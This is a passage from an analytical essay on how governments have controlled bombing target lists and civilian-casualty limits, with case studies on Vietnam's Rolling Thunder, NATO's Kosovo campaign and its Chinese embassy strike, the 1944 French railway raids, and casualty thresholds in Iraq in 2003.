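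The slow releases also changed what commanders asked for. The Joint Chiefs often left out targets they expected the White House to refuse, so that others would get more attention. Phuc Yen, the main base for the North's jet fighters, was missing from some weekly lists for this reason. McNamara then told the Senate subcommittee that the base had sometimes not been on the recommended list because its fighters were inactive and attacking it would gain nothing. But Admiral Sharp had recommended it every time. An official who saw only the final list would have misjudged what the military wanted.

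The White House told officers to avoid targets in populated areas, but subordinate commanders who feared an incident banned them altogether. Nobody told the Joint Chiefs or the commanders why a particular target had been rejected, so they had to guess which rule had excluded it.

### Was this what the law required?

Parks, who lectured on the law of war at American staff colleges, thinks the restrictions went far beyond what that law requires. It forbids attacks on civilians as such and attacks that cause excessive civilian deaths. The White House at first tried to keep deaths low, but eventually approved only targets where it expected very few. Parks also thinks officials included people they should have left out when counting civilian deaths. He argues that workers inside a military target did not legally shield it from attack, and that people who moved military supplies or fired rifles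 at aircraft were taking part in the war. He holds North Vietnam responsible for the deaths that followed when it parked convoys in residential streets.

He is probably right that lawyers did not set the standard. He found no sign that McNamara or the White House ever asked for advice on the law of war, apart from the general counsel's approval of the original list. John McNaughton, a lawyer who ran International Security Affairs, declined to consult the Pentagon's specialists because, he said, a lawyer did not need to talk to other lawyers.

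But the law sets only an upper limit on force, and Johnson was free to use less for political reasons. Parks also reads the law permissively. He thought that, historically, civilian deaths violated it only when they were numerous enough to shock the conscience of the world, and that they were usually judged over the whole campaign rather than for each target. Later American practice moved away from this, since the 2009 casualty method works one target at a time. Parks's claim that the United States would undoubtedly have won if officials had followed legal advice depends on what bombing the extra targets would have achieved.

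### The oil strikes

The bombing of North Vietnam's oil offers the best evidence on this question, because the Joint Chiefs called oil the most important target they had not yet hit, and Johnson eventually let them hit it.

The Joint Chiefs included oil in a list of recommended strikes on 2 September 1965, but McNamara rejected the list as a dangerous escalation. In November they proposed a systematic attack on oil storage and distribution, but Johnson stopped all bombing for 37 days over the new year to test whether the North would negotiate. By late March 1966 McNamara had changed his mind and recommended bombing seven of the nine oil sites on the Joint Chiefs' list. Johnson deferred the decision because South Vietnam was in political turmoil.

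President Johnson approved the strikes around the end of May. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, asked him to reconsider. Rusk then asked him to wait until a Canadian envoy had visited Hanoi, and the envoy came back with nothing. Sharp received orders to attack at first light on 24 June. Bad weather delayed the raid by a day, a press leak led Washington to cancel it, and the aircraft finally attacked on 29 June.

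The White House required crews to wait for clear skies. It also told commanders to use experienced pilots as far as possible, choose a single line of attack that avoided populated areas, and not strike air defences in those areas. Sharp had promised fewer than 50 civilian casualties.

The first damage reports were very good. By 1 August, military intelligence thought the raids had destroyed 70 per cent of the North's large storage tanks. But the North had lost only 7 per cent of its smaller, dispersed stores. In September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that they could see no oil shortage.

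Parks blames this kind of result on delay. Gradual bombing gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies, and American photographs show oil drums in fishing villages and along the tops of dikes, where the rules protected them. Almost ten months passed between the first request and the attack, and the debate was not kept quiet. It seems very likely that an attack in September 1965 would have destroyed a larger share of the oil.

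The delay in bombing the main oil stores reduced the damage, but there is little evidence that an earlier raid would have stopped the trucks. An intelligence estimate in February 1966 predicted that heavier bombing, including attacks on oil, would not stop the North from supporting more fighting in the South that year. Three weeks before the raid, the CIA predicted much the same about bombing the main oil stores. These forecasts were right, though the analysts may have assumed that the North had already begun dispersing its oil.

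### Did the limits cost aircrews their lives?

White House control of targets almost certainly did doom the bombing. The clearest example is its handling of surface-to-air missiles. American forces first detected missile sites in April 1965, and the Joint Chiefs asked to bomb them. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, recalled in his memoirs that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, scoffed at the idea that the North Vietnamese would use the missiles. On 24 July one of them brought down an American aircraft. President Johnson then allowed attacks on sites south of the 20th parallel that were firing at aircraft. By the end of the year, however, there were more than 60 sites around Hanoi and Haiphong, where the rules remained tight.

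North Vietnam's surface-to-air missiles had a range of 17 nautical miles, so a site inside the prohibited area around Hanoi could hit aircraft well outside it, and American crews were not allowed to attack the site. Crews avoided the missiles by flying in at 12,000 to 15,000 feet instead of 25,000 to 30,000, but this brought them within range of the anti-aircraft guns that caused most of the campaign's losses. Weekly target packages made things worse because the North could predict the next routes and move its few missiles beside them.

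The limits also sent crews after targets that were hardly worth the risk. One pilot wrote to Senator Stuart Symington that he expected to risk his life but disliked risking it to bomb "an empty barracks or a bus". He later disappeared, and probably died, while attacking a single truck on his 77th mission.

Parks gives no figure for how many deaths the rules caused. The areas around Hanoi and Haiphong had the heaviest defences in the country, so opening them to bombing in 1966 or 1967 would also have killed crews. The case that the rules increased deaths is much stronger for early 1965, before most of those defences existed.

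The same rules surely protected many people near targets that Johnson refused, but they may have put some other civilians in more danger. Once the North Vietnamese understood that crews usually could not attack missiles in populated areas, they put missiles and guns there whenever they could. Missiles that missed sometimes fell back and exploded on the ground, and crews under attack dropped their bombs early to get away.

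### Did they keep China out?

China had sent an army to fight the Americans in Korea, but it did not do so in Vietnam. Officials who had feared Chinese intervention could count this as a success. One of them, George Ball, the under-secretary of state, had warned Johnson in January 1966 that resuming the bombing after the pause would create a grave danger of war with China.

Other officials were less worried. Richard Helms of the CIA estimated in December 1965 that neither China nor the Soviet Union would actively intervene if the United States bombed North Vietnam's oil. Johnson ordered the bombing, and the North Vietnamese used the attacks to get more aid from both countries. The same happened when he approved strikes on steelworks, power plants and airfields in 1967. In August of that year China shot down two American aircraft that had strayed into its airspace, but the war did not widen.

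The decision not to invade was probably the most important limit. In early 1968 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, reviewed several options, including mining the harbours and all-out bombing, and expected only an invasion to provoke an unacceptable Chinese or Soviet reaction. This fits the Korean case, where the Chinese warning was about an advancing army. The buffer zone along the border also made sense because pilots easily strayed, and it restricted the bombing fairly little. It is much harder to see how sparing a steelworks near Thai Nguyen until 1967 kept China out.

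Still, nobody in Washington could know this in 1965, and no one can know how China would have reacted if the full list had been bombed in twelve weeks. China tolerated each new target after seeing the last one bombed, so the gradual pace may have helped keep it calm. The CIA also thought that mining the harbours would provoke the Soviet Union too much, and the American ambassador in Moscow repeatedly warned of a strong reaction.

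### Did they lose the campaign?

Parks thinks White House control doomed the bombing, and he makes a good argument that the slow campaign gave North Vietnam time to organise half a million people to repair roads and move supplies, put another quarter of a million on anti-aircraft guns, and import 2,000 generators before American bombers reached the power plants.

Officials also disagreed about where to attack the supply line. McNamara said that it made no physical difference whether the United States stopped a rifle on its way into North Vietnam or on its way out. Harold Brown, the air force secretary and himself a civilian, compared the supply routes to the flow of heat through a material, where a barrier near the source does more than one near the far end. He argued that if the bombing of the north stopped, far more goods would pass the 20th parallel, and extra attacks further south could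 not make up for it.

In 1967 officials approved enough of the northern targets to partly test the argument made by Brown's side. By late May the CIA calculated that bombing had destroyed 87 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Yet Helms told McNamara in June that neither shifting the bombing to the south nor attacking transport in the north more heavily would reduce the flow of men and supplies enough to weaken Hanoi's will. Supporters of the original plan can fairly reply that the test came two years late. But the generators explain only how the North coped without its power stations, not how its forces in the South could keep fighting after the loss of so many bridges, trucks and oil tanks.

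The better explanation for the failure of Rolling Thunder is that communist forces in the South needed very little from the North, because before 1968 they fought mostly a guerrilla war. *Air Power and Limited War* (Clodfelter, 1987) gives this as one of several reasons for the failure. The political scientist Robert Pape has also argued that bombing could do little against a guerrilla war that needed few supplies.

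Clodfelter counts Johnson's controls among the causes of the campaign's failure. He traces them to what he calls negative objectives, aims that a government can reach only by holding back force. Johnson wanted an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, which called for more bombing, and he wanted China and the Soviet Union to stay out, which called for less. But civilian leaders also disagreed about what the campaign was for, and air force leaders still believed that destroying vital industries would break an enemy's ability and will to fight. The military managed the air war inefficiently, and monsoons hampered flying for six months of every year. Changing how the White House chose targets at the Tuesday lunch would not have fixed most of these problems.

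White House controls made a weak campaign weaker and more expensive, but they probably did not decide its outcome. The Joint Chiefs' plan might have done a great deal of damage in twelve weeks. But it could have won the war only if that damage had made North Vietnam's leaders give up, because their forces in the South could have carried on without most of what the bombs destroyed.

### What changed in 1972

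Airmen who disagree usually point to President Richard Nixon's bombing campaigns of 1972. Linebacker ran from May to October, and Linebacker II lasted eleven days in December. Nixon allowed attacks that Johnson had refused, and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973.

Clodfelter agrees that the Linebacker campaigns helped Nixon get what he wanted, but the restrictions were only one of the things that had changed. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam had launched the Easter Offensive, a conventional invasion, and American bombing doctrine suited that kind of war. New guided bombs were far more accurate, and the invasion began just before the best flying weather of the year. Nixon also wanted less than Johnson had. He needed to withdraw American troops without the South falling to the communists straight away, as it eventually did in 1975, and a bargain on those terms was easier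 to reach.

Nixon could loosen the rules partly because he had improved relations with both China and the Soviet Union and had less reason to fear that either would enter the war. Clodfelter lists this diplomacy, the withdrawal of American ground troops and the open invasion among the things that removed many of the old controls. Because these conditions changed along with the rules, comparing 1972 with 1965 can't isolate the effect of the rules. The change in the enemy's way of fighting seems more likely to be the main cause of the different results, because a conventional army on the move uses far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas do.

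Some limits on targets remained in 1972. American aircraft finally attacked the guns and radars that North Vietnam had placed on the Red River dikes, but they used napalm, cluster bombs and cannon fire, which could kill the crews without breaking the dikes. According to Parks, neither military nor civilian leaders seriously proposed flooding the delta during the war.

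## What happens when several governments can each veto a target?

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 had to satisfy nineteen governments, whereas the targets President Johnson's lunch guests chose in North Vietnam had to satisfy only one. The campaign, Operation Allied Force, aimed to make the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, stop his forces' violence against the ethnic Albanian majority in Kosovo, a province of Serbia, and let refugees return. It began on 24 March and lasted 78 days, although NATO had planned for about two days.

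### Who approved what

The United States proposed most of the targets, because it had most of the satellites and drones. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth 2001), a study that the US Air Force commissioned from the research institute RAND, describes the steps that followed. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at the US European Command in Germany compiled a file on each target and assessed the danger to civilians, and lawyers checked the result. A coordination board then passed the target to Admiral James Ellis in Naples, who passed it to General Wesley Clark, the commander of both NATO and American forces in Europe. Clark looked at every target himself, and politicians could still withdraw a target after he had done so.

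The North Atlantic Council, where all 19 governments sit, voted on phases of the campaign and new categories of target rather than individual targets. In the first week, its members also agreed to let Javier Solana, NATO's secretary general, decide on sensitive targets for them. In *Bombing by Committee*, a reconstruction for the Washington Post, Priest (1999) calls it a myth that 19 leaders ran the air war together. Solana took his cues from Washington, London and Paris.

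France gained a say over targets on 3 April, after President Jacques Chirac watched the Yugoslav interior ministry explode and realised how far the bombing had moved beyond the original plan. He asked President Bill Clinton for a part in every crucial decision. Clinton said approvals were already too slow but agreed, provided the leaders settled in advance what each could veto. Chirac chose a veto over targets in Montenegro, the small Yugoslav republic that was trying to stay out of the war. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, chose a veto over targets for B-52 bombers flying from Britain. All three leaders would review any target where a strike might cause high casualties or affect many civilians, such as the power grid, the telephone system and buildings in central Belgrade.

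Lambeth agrees that no other government reviewed individual targets, but he reports that the Dutch refused to let NATO bomb Milosevic's palace because it held a Rembrandt. If the story is true, a government with no agreed right of review could still block a target by objecting firmly enough.

### How the list grew

NATO's governments approved only about 50 targets before the campaign, mostly air defences and none in central Belgrade, according to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a study by the US Congress's auditors. Aircraft attacked them all in three nights, so planners had to find and clear new targets while the bombing went on. The master target file grew from 169 entries to more than 976 by early June, but these were nominations, and Lambeth warns that getting each one approved remained hard until the end.

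By the end of the first month, as many as 80 per cent of strikes were on fixed targets that NATO had already hit, a practice aircrews called "bouncing rubble". NATO repeated some strikes because the Serbs had repaired the targets, but the main reasons were that approved targets were scarce and Clark wanted to keep bombing anyway.

The commanding general approved 778 fixed targets, but 495 of them, or 64 per cent, also needed approval from someone higher. GAO found that the higher approval often took another two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still pending when the war ended. Later in the campaign, the governments let the general approve mobile targets on his own authority, along with fixed targets where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties.

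Approving targets one at a time also split up targets that planners needed to attack together. Planners who wanted to stop production at an oil refinery submitted several targets there and got permission for only some. Crews attacked those, and the refinery kept part of its capacity. Such a raid exposes crews and people living nearby to most of the danger of a full attack without achieving its purpose.

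### What France delayed, and what it refused

NATO's political leaders often rejected targets and later approved them. On the sixth day Clark asked to attack the defence and interior ministries in Belgrade, and they told him it was "premature". Five days later Chirac saw the interior ministry burning. Clark waited more than a month for permission to hit Milosevic's villa at Dobanovci.

French objections mostly ended the same way. In the second week of April the Yugoslavs began hiding aircraft in bunkers at Podgorica air base in Montenegro, where France opposed any bombing. Clark and three of Clinton's most senior officials called their counterparts in Paris, and Clark had approval by the next morning. American naval aircraft struck the base on 15 April.

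NATO took longer to hit the 23-storey Socialist Party headquarters in Belgrade. The planners' sheet for the three leaders gave a worst case of 350 deaths, including 250 people living in nearby flats. Washington and London approved, but the French hesitated because the building also housed television and radio studios. They agreed in time for a raid on 12 April, but an American general called it off in mid-flight because he had heard that journalists were inside. When Clark tried to reschedule it, the French asked for "more study". Four cruise missiles hit the building in the early hours of 21 April, and NATO bombed the state television building two days later. Priest found no authoritative death toll, but Yugoslav reports gave a total of ten for the two attacks. The Pentagon caused at least six days of the delay because it wanted to protect the journalists.

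French objections changed the weapon first used against Yugoslavia's power grid. American commanders wanted to attack the grid in the first week and suggested cutting transmission lines, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. The French called that unacceptable, so the Americans offered a secret weapon that short-circuits power lines by dropping spools of carbon-graphite thread across them. On 3 May it blacked out 70 per cent of Yugoslavia, but most of the power was back within a day. Three weeks later France agreed to heavier strikes, which cut electricity for days and disrupted the water supply. Without the French objections, Serbian civilians would probably have lost two months of fairly reliable electricity.

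Priest counted only one target that France refused outright, a bridge over the Sava in Belgrade where scores of volunteers stood as human shields. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, remembered it as a target that nobody should waste time requesting. His remark suggests that a count of refusals understates how many targets the veto ruled out, because it omits those that nobody submitted for fear of refusal. The Joint Chiefs had left Phuc Yen airfield off some of their lists for Johnson for the same reason.

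### Governments that supply the bases and the bombers

Blair had the right to review B-52 targets because Britain supplied the runway. Lambeth describes other allies who would not let aircraft based on their soil attack certain targets, or who would not hit a target themselves but let someone else do it. Such a refusal is weaker than Chirac's because it rules out only particular aircraft, and planners can often give the target to a ship or another base. It can still cause long delays. Macedonia, already overwhelmed by refugees, declined to host the Apache attack helicopters that Clark wanted for hunting Serbian tanks, so he sent them to Albania. The first battalion took 17 days to arrive. None of the helicopters flew a combat mission, though that was mainly because American leaders feared the Serbian air defences.

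The United States had by far the most leverage of any supplier. It provided 700 of the 1,055 aircraft and more than 90 per cent of the refuelling planes, according to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, and its aircraft flew about 80 per cent of the strike sorties. It could therefore stop almost any attack by withholding its forces. It also kept its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles under American command and withheld the details of hundreds of their missions from the allies, partly for fear of leaks. Outsiders reviewed the targets for these weapons only if they were in Montenegro, were politically significant or lay near civilians.

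But the United States also depended on its allies. After the war Shelton and William Cohen, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the campaign would have been impossible without the allies' bases, airspace and political support. Letting allies veto targets was part of what the United States gave in return.

### Did the vetoes prolong the war?

Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air operation, thought allied vetoes restricted the bombing too much. According to Tully's (1999) report for the broadcaster RFE/RL, he told the Senate that October that he would have cut Belgrade's electricity, destroyed the Danube bridges and hit five or six headquarters in the capital on the first night. He complained that France had a veto despite flying less than 8 per cent of the strikes, and he blamed American civilian leaders for not putting more pressure on Paris.

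Clark, testifying beside Short, conceded that stronger American pressure and a more decisive use of force would have shortened the war. But both men agreed with Senator Carl Levin that the results were the best anyone could hope for from 19 countries. Clark had limited his planners to a short operation because he was convinced the alliance's political leaders would not accept a longer one. He defended the limits by arguing that NATO could not have fought without them.

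GAO's interviews give Short some support. Several senior officials estimated that the campaign lasted two to three times longer than necessary, and one thought that an early American plan would have finished it in a few weeks. But these officials had wanted to fight differently, so their opinions are weak evidence. Lambeth's account of why Milosevic gave in is more useful. One likely pressure came from his wealthy associates, who had money in the factories and utilities that NATO was destroying around Belgrade. NATO allowed strikes on many of those targets only after a month, which suggests that the delay mattered.

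Other pressures on Milosevic could not have come on the first night, whatever NATO bombed. A United Nations tribunal indicted him for war crimes in late May, Russia withdrew its support about a week later, and an invasion began to look possible only around the same time. The weather also ruined more than half the planned bombing sorties on 20 of the first 35 days. Short's superior, Clark, disagreed with him about targets too. Clark's top priority was the Serbian forces in Kosovo, but Short thought bombing them was mostly a waste of effort. Short would therefore have had to fight for his Belgrade targets even without the French.

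It is also hard to prove that the limits held the alliance together. GAO says only that the allies stayed united "perhaps" because of them. But support for the war was visibly weak. Some senior American officials doubted that the campaign would have started if certain allies had known it would take nearly three months. Part of one coalition government threatened to leave office if NATO used ground troops. A resolution authorising the air war failed in the US House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 vote.

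NATO's leaders agreed to hit much harder at a summit on 23 to 25 April, after a month of television pictures of expelled Kosovo Albanians. Short's plan needed their consent before those pictures existed, and he probably would not have got it. His complaint is much stronger for the weeks after the summit, when governments had accepted the wider campaign but individual targets still waited for approval. The vetoes probably lengthened the war, but by less than his colleagues believed. A slightly shorter war would have done little for the refugees, since Milosevic had nearly finished driving them out by the third week.

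### The Chinese embassy

On 7 May an American B-2 bomber dropped three satellite-guided bombs on a building in New Belgrade and hit it exactly where the planners intended. The target folder listed the building as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency, but it was the Chinese embassy. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists according to the Los Angeles Times (1999), or four people according to Lambeth, and injured more than 20 others.

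The mistake began with the search for new targets. Clark was pressing planners to find 2,000, and the CIA, which does not usually propose targets during a war, was asked to help. Its Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no particular expertise in Yugoslavia or in targeting, nominated the only target the agency selected in the whole campaign.

The CIA had the right street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director George Tenet testified that in mid-April an officer looked for the address on two local maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them marked the Directorate. The officer then estimated its position with "intersection" and "resection", techniques soldiers learn for locating a distant point from known ones. Tenet said these are fine for finding a general location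 but nobody should use them for aerial targeting. They led the officer to a building about a block from the right one.

None of the three maps showed the Chinese embassy at its actual site, where it had moved from Old Belgrade in 1996. Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015) gives the official American explanation, which is that the 1997 map still had the embassy at its old address and showed an unidentified building on the real site. The targeting databases also had the old address, so when staff checked the coordinates against protected places, they found no embassy. Tenet also admitted in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (1999) that the CIA had no written procedure for officers who nominated targets.

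An unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times (*CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*) that staff of the Joint Chiefs, the US European Command and NATO headquarters then validated the nomination, as the procedure required. A mid-level CIA analyst who knew the intended target raised questions that nobody resolved, and working-level staff at the European Command had doubts but did not tell their superiors before the strike.

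How much protection three reviews give depends on where the reviewers get their information. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reviewer independently catches four out of five wrong targets. Together, the three would let through only one in 125. But if they all look the building up in the same database and the entry is wrong, all three will pass it, and adding more reviewers who use that database won't help. The weakness seen in 1999 appeared again in 2026, in the case of an Iranian school at Minab. Extra reviews help when someone has separate knowledge, as the CIA analyst did, and the standing to stop the strike.

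Tenet told Congress that no one preparing an attack on an arms agency would reasonably have asked where the Chinese embassy was. That is a fair defense of the officer with the maps, but a poor one for the reviewers, whose job included asking what stood at the coordinates. When planners in the 1991 Gulf War were unsure where an embassy was, they telephoned or wrote to foreign governments, so their answer didn't depend on an American database.

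China did not believe the explanation and argued that American technology was too good for such an accident. The bombs had also hit the part of the embassy that housed the defence attaché and, by many accounts, an important intelligence post. Most of the evidence for a mistake comes from the American government, which had an obvious interest in the bombing being seen as one. Still, Lambeth is probably right to reject the idea that the attack was deliberate, because officials in Washington could hardly have kept the plan secret, and the foreseeable damage to relations with China far outweighed anything NATO could gain.

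In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), deputy defence secretary John Hamre promised Congress new targeting procedures, and NATO officials announced that people with first-hand knowledge would review every target. Meanwhile, the bombing of Belgrade stopped for two weeks. Lambeth says politicians ordered the halt, while Priest thinks NATO had run out of important targets in the city. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pause in Strikes on Belgrade May Be Permanent*, officials denied any change of policy but admitted privately that they would now risk a strike in the centre only for a target of great strategic value. On the first day after the bombing resumed, NATO aircraft accidentally damaged the Libyan embassy, the homes of three European ambassadors, and a hospital, where four civilians died.

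## Do limits on expected civilian deaths restrain a target list?

Late in the Kosovo war, NATO's governments let the commanding general approve fixed targets himself if planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. Governments have set such limits on single strikes and on whole campaigns. In the spring of 1944, the British government tried both at once for bombing that put French civilians at risk.

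### The French railways

Allied armies were due to land in Normandy that June, and the Germans would send reinforcements by train. By late January the scientist Solly Zuckerman had proposed bombing 79 railway centres in France and Belgium, especially their repair yards, so that the Germans would struggle to repair lines cut by later, smaller raids. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, wanted the plan, and his British deputy, Air Marshal Arthur Tedder, was its main advocate.

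*How Many Frenchmen Did You Kill?* (Dodd and Knapp, 2008) describes two separate arguments about bombing French rail yards. The bomber commanders objected first, on military grounds. Arthur Harris, who led the British force, said his crews could not bomb accurately enough, and his American counterpart, Carl Spaatz, preferred to attack German oil. Test raids on two rail yards in early March proved Harris wrong, and the military argument was over by the end of the month.

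Two senior officers then warned Winston Churchill, the prime minister, to expect between 80,000 and 160,000 civilian casualties, including 20,000 to 40,000 deaths. Later accounts often repeat only the casualty figures, which a reader could easily mistake for death tolls. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War on the Rails* gives 160,000 casualties, and Langworth, in *Did Eisenhower Offer to Quit Over WW2 Bombing Policy?*, mentions estimated losses as high as 80,000.

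Churchill doubted that "slaughtering" French civilians would bring much military benefit, and he feared a lasting breach with France. Every politician on the Defence Committee opposed the plan except the air minister. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, worried about relations with France after the war, in a Europe that was already looking towards Russia. He thought the French might forgive deaths in the heat of battle, but not deaths the Allies had calculated beforehand.

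The ministers argued through April and into May while the bombing went on. By 26 April aircraft had already hit 32 of the 79 targets, and the head of the army had dropped his opposition because he did not want to change plans six weeks before the landings. Planners had also lowered the casualty estimate after finding that they had overestimated the weight of bombs they needed. Churchill proposed a limit of 10,000 French dead for the whole programme. Tedder agreed to confine the bombing to places where planners expected no more than 100 deaths.

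The War Cabinet appealed to Eisenhower, who replied on 2 May that the success of the landings depended on the plan. Tedder, the plan's chief advocate, had drafted the reply, so the ministers had in effect appealed to him. Churchill then turned to President Franklin Roosevelt, who fully backed Eisenhower and set no limit of his own. Kiger writes in a popular account that Eisenhower threatened to resign over the railway plan. The threat was probably at least partly about who would control the heavy bombers, a dispute the Allied chiefs of staff settled in his favour in late March.

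### Tedder's running count

Churchill could not enforce the ceiling of 10,000 deaths without taking British bombers back from Eisenhower on the eve of the invasion, so he could only ask Tedder about the count, in one-line notes such as "How does your score stand now?" On 23 May Tedder reported 6,062 deaths, which left him a "credit balance" of 3,938. He was using German and French government figures, which he assumed were too high. A week later, after a weekend of heavy raids, the total from the same sources was 10,776.

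The count of civilian deaths had passed Churchill's limit of 10,000, but the railway raids continued until the day before the landings. By July Tedder's estimate had fallen back below 10,000. A French historian's accounts of individual raids, which omit some targets further south, add up to just under 11,000 deaths. Dodd and Knapp therefore think the programme probably did not exceed Churchill's limit by much.

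The limit of 100 deaths at each target was less effective. If all 79 targets had stayed within it, the total could not have passed 7,900. According to the same French historian, raids on Juvisy, Noisy-le-Sec and Rouen on 18 April killed about 1,500 people in total.

It is hard to say how many lives the two limits saved. The death toll was roughly a quarter to a half of the first forecast, but much of that gap exists because the forecast was too high. The limit on each place probably did keep some of the most crowded rail yards off the list. The ceiling made one named officer answer to the prime minister for the total, week after week, which no minister managed over Vietnam or Kosovo. But Tedder's phrase "credit balance" shows that he had come to see deaths below 10,000 as an allowance he was free to use.

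The ceiling applied only to the railway programme. After the landings, control of the bombing passed to Eisenhower's headquarters, and raids that would earlier have needed Cabinet approval no longer did. Bombing in support of two ground attacks at Caen in July killed some 2,000 residents, and the September raids on Le Havre killed more than 1,500. Churchill had told Roosevelt that once Allied soldiers were dying faster, "a new proportion establishes itself in men's minds". When Tedder warned him that the deaths at Caen and elsewhere would "dwarf" those from the railway plan, Churchill did not follow it up.

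### Thirty deaths in Iraq

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any planned air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them, according to *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), which drew on a briefing by the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley.

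Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders, called 30 expected civilian deaths "the magic number" in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007). Below that number, neither Rumsfeld nor President George W. Bush needed to know about a strike. Accounts of the rule differ. Garlasco said a strike needed approval at 30, while Gordon puts the threshold above 30. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* counts "casualties", which would normally include the wounded.

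The number of referrals is uncertain too. A senior officer at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, told Human Rights Watch that the command had a list of 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates. Officers briefed these up to Bush, and aircraft hit 20. The senior officer may have been counting only targets planned before the war, or Moseley may have been counting several strikes on the same target. Neither man mentioned a civilian official refusing a target. Civilian officials could have refused the four to eight targets that were not hit, but the army's advance could also have made those targets irrelevant.

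The threshold may well have saved lives even though Rumsfeld approved every target sent to him. The same officer said that planners had started with more than 11,000 aiming points, and that "many were thrown out, many were mitigated" before anything reached the president. Mitigating a target means lowering its casualty estimate, for example by using a smaller bomb or attacking at night. Officers had a good reason to do this work first, because they knew that any target with an estimate above 30 would go to Rumsfeld. Human Rights Watch spent a month investigating in Iraq and found that the estimates had worked well for most planned targets.

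The limit on expected civilian deaths restrained strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders much less. Aircraft carried out 50 of these strikes at short notice and killed none of the intended targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of them in detail.

| Place | Intended target | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura farm, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | 1 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad | Saddam's half-brother Watban | 6 |
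| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | about 18 |

All four death tolls are below 30, so the rule would not have required Rumsfeld's approval for any of these strikes, even if the deaths had been forecast perfectly. Bush did order the attack on the farm himself, as the opening strike of the war, but he did so because of who was supposed to be there.

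The intelligence was the weak point because American forces often located leaders by tracking their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres. The caller could have been anywhere within about 31,400 square metres, while the bombs that fell on al-Mansur normally landed within about 13 metres of their aiming point. That attack took 45 minutes from the first report to the explosion, and a Defense Department official admitted that the casualty estimate was inadequate because of the rush.

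Even a careful casualty estimate does not measure the chance that the targeted person is in the building, so a strike with a small chance of success can pass the limit as easily as one that is nearly certain to succeed. No one in authority stopped the leadership strikes as the failures added up. A senior Central Command officer said the system for assessing results was "broken" and could not keep up with the fighting.

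The threshold also covered only air strikes. Human Rights Watch found that cluster munitions in populated areas caused more civilian casualties than anything else, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. Ground forces fired most of the cluster munitions that harmed civilians.

### How a threshold becomes a permission

A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike does not cap the total across a target list. Suppose a commander must refer any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians to the defence secretary. If planners produce a hundred strikes expected to kill 29 civilians each, no civilian official sees any of them, though the expected total is 2,900 deaths.

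Estimates can land just under the limit without anyone cheating. Planners who reduce a strike's expected civilian deaths from 40 to 29 by choosing a smaller bomb have followed the rule as intended, and if the estimate is right, 11 fewer people will die. But the rule gives them no reason to reduce the number further, to 15. An officer in a hurry could also get from 40 to 29 by assuming that fewer people will be at home, and the form that reaches the commander would look much the same.

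A strike can also fall below the threshold despite carrying a small chance of many deaths. If a strike has a one in ten chance of killing 200 people and a nine in ten chance of killing nobody, its expected toll is 20. That is below the threshold, although most ministers would surely want to hear about the strike.

With a cumulative ceiling of 1,000 expected deaths, the first 34 of the hundred strikes would use up 986, and the thirty-fifth would need a higher official's decision. The official would then have to consider the whole campaign, including what the first 34 strikes had achieved. Such a review might have been very useful after the first few dozen attempts on Iraqi leaders, all of which failed.

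But a ceiling on total deaths doesn't prevent a single strike from killing many people. A commander could cause 900 of the 1,000 permitted deaths on the first night and still be within the limit. Somebody also has to count the deaths, and in 1944 Tedder had to rely on the enemy's figures. Adding up forecasts instead is easier, but under the American method of 2009 planners stop once the risk counts as "low", so most targets never get a number and would enter the total as zero.

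The two kinds of limit therefore work better together, as the British intended in 1944. A government that wants to know how many deaths its threshold permits also needs to regularly add up the deaths forecast for strikes below it, which Rumsfeld's rule did not require.

Whoever sets the limit on expected civilian deaths bears much of the responsibility for what happens under it, whether the people applying it are planners in Iraq, officers following the reported casualty limits in Gaza, or operators of targeting software. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made this point to a congressional human rights commission in 2026, according to Military Times. He argued that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine is working within a framework that people defined.

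### Near certainty, and who has to be certain

For strikes outside recognised war zones, American presidents have mostly used a standard of certainty instead of a number. President Barack Obama's guidance of May 2013 required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians, which amounts to a limit of about zero expected civilian deaths. The target also had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans. Civilians checked the proposals in White House committees of senior officials.

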